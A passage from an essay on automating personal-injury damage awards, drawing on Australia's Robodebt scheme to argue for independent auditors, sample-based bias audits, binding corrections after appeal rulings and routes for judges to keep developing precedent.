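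The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, explained why the tribunal's rulings had so little effect. Each ruling decided only the individual case, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where decisions were public, but it accepted its defeats and went on sending letters to other people. The Commission recommended publishing important first-level rulings and ensuring that senior officials heard about them.

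Government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, so better communication would not have been enough. An authoritative ruling would have threatened the government's expected savings. By early 2017 journalists and welfare lawyers also understood how the averaging worked, so the scheme continued for almost three years after its method became public.

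In a damages scheme, the state would not usually be collecting the money, and a court would have less reason to protect a faulty program. But insurers could have the same incentive as the Australian government. In the earlier example, they save £1.5 million because the machine undervalues back injuries by £300 each. If 50 of those claimants appeal, the insurers could settle with each for an extra £2,000, or £100,000 in total, and no judge would rule on the error. The claimants would be sensible to accept, since each would receive far more than the £300 they had lost.

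### Finding errors that nobody appeals

Publishing a rule lets outsiders recalculate awards and look for mistakes. A charity could spot that a table still used last year's inflation figure even if no claimant noticed. Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that someone must also have the legal power to act on what outsiders find. An independent auditor could have that power, including the right to bring a test case that the parties could not settle privately.

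The auditor would need access to closed claims as well as appeals. The earlier audit of 625 awards was large enough to reveal a £300 shortfall in one type of injury, but finding out whether the machine treats two groups differently takes more work. If judges revalue 625 women's awards and 625 men's, and each valuation has noise of £2,500, the noise in the difference between the groups is:

£2,500 × √(2/625) = £141

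A £300 difference would be detectable, though not by a wide margin. At two hours per file, the audit would take 2,500 hours, a third of the 7,500 hours that judges spend on trials in the earlier example. The auditor should first run the much quicker test of changing only the claimant's sex on a file, although this could miss a model that awards women too little because of their occupations.

The last safeguard is an appeal ruling that binds the whole system. Suppose a court decides that the £5,000 for persistent pain should have been £7,000. The operator of a rule-based program can change one number, list the 400 awards that used the old one and tell the insurers to pay another £800,000. Human negotiators may take much longer to adjust, as the complaints about insurers since the Supreme Court's ruling on mixed injuries suggest, but the program's advantage depends on somebody having a duty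 to correct it.

Correcting a learned model is harder. One new judgment has little influence among thousands of old ones, and giving that judgment more weight in retraining could change awards for injuries the court never considered. The operator could add an explicit rule that overrides the model on that point. If no simple rule would work, judges themselves should value the affected injuries until the new version has passed its tests.

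To prevent another Robodebt, the law could give the operator 60 days after a ruling against its method to change the system or appeal. The operator would have to publish its response, so it could not accept the ruling in one case and keep using the same method in the others.

### Precedent when judges decide fewer cases

Vos sees a risk that the law will stop developing if machines make all the decisions. Changes such as the French courts' recognition of the lost chance to raise a family might no longer happen. Vos therefore expects humans to remain responsible for final appeals and for developing legal principles.

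A few appeals may be enough for that. The Supreme Court needed only two test claims to settle the method for tens of thousands of mixed whiplash injuries. County court awards do not bind other judges anyway. An automated scheme might produce more judicial decisions than there are now, as it would at the 20% appeal rate in the earlier example.

The worry is more convincing for the sums themselves, because judges and the published guidelines need new awards as much as a learned model does. Judges would produce many of these awards, and stay in practice, by revaluing random files for an audit.

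A random sample would still contain few rare injuries. If one claim in 500 involves the loss of an eye, an audit of 625 awards would include about one such claim. The simplest solution is to send every claim for a rare injury directly to a judge. She would publish her reasons, and the machine would not assess that type of injury until there were enough of her awards to train it on.

Courts can still recognise a new kind of loss only if someone brings a claim for it, and few claimants would risk their own money to establish a principle. If a claim raises a point that no court has decided, the scheme could pay for the appeal and protect the claimant from the other side's costs. Somebody would have to identify such claims, because a program that sorts claims into existing categories is likely to put them in the nearest one. The form therefore needs a box where claimants can describe a loss that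 the categories leave out, and a person has to read the answers.
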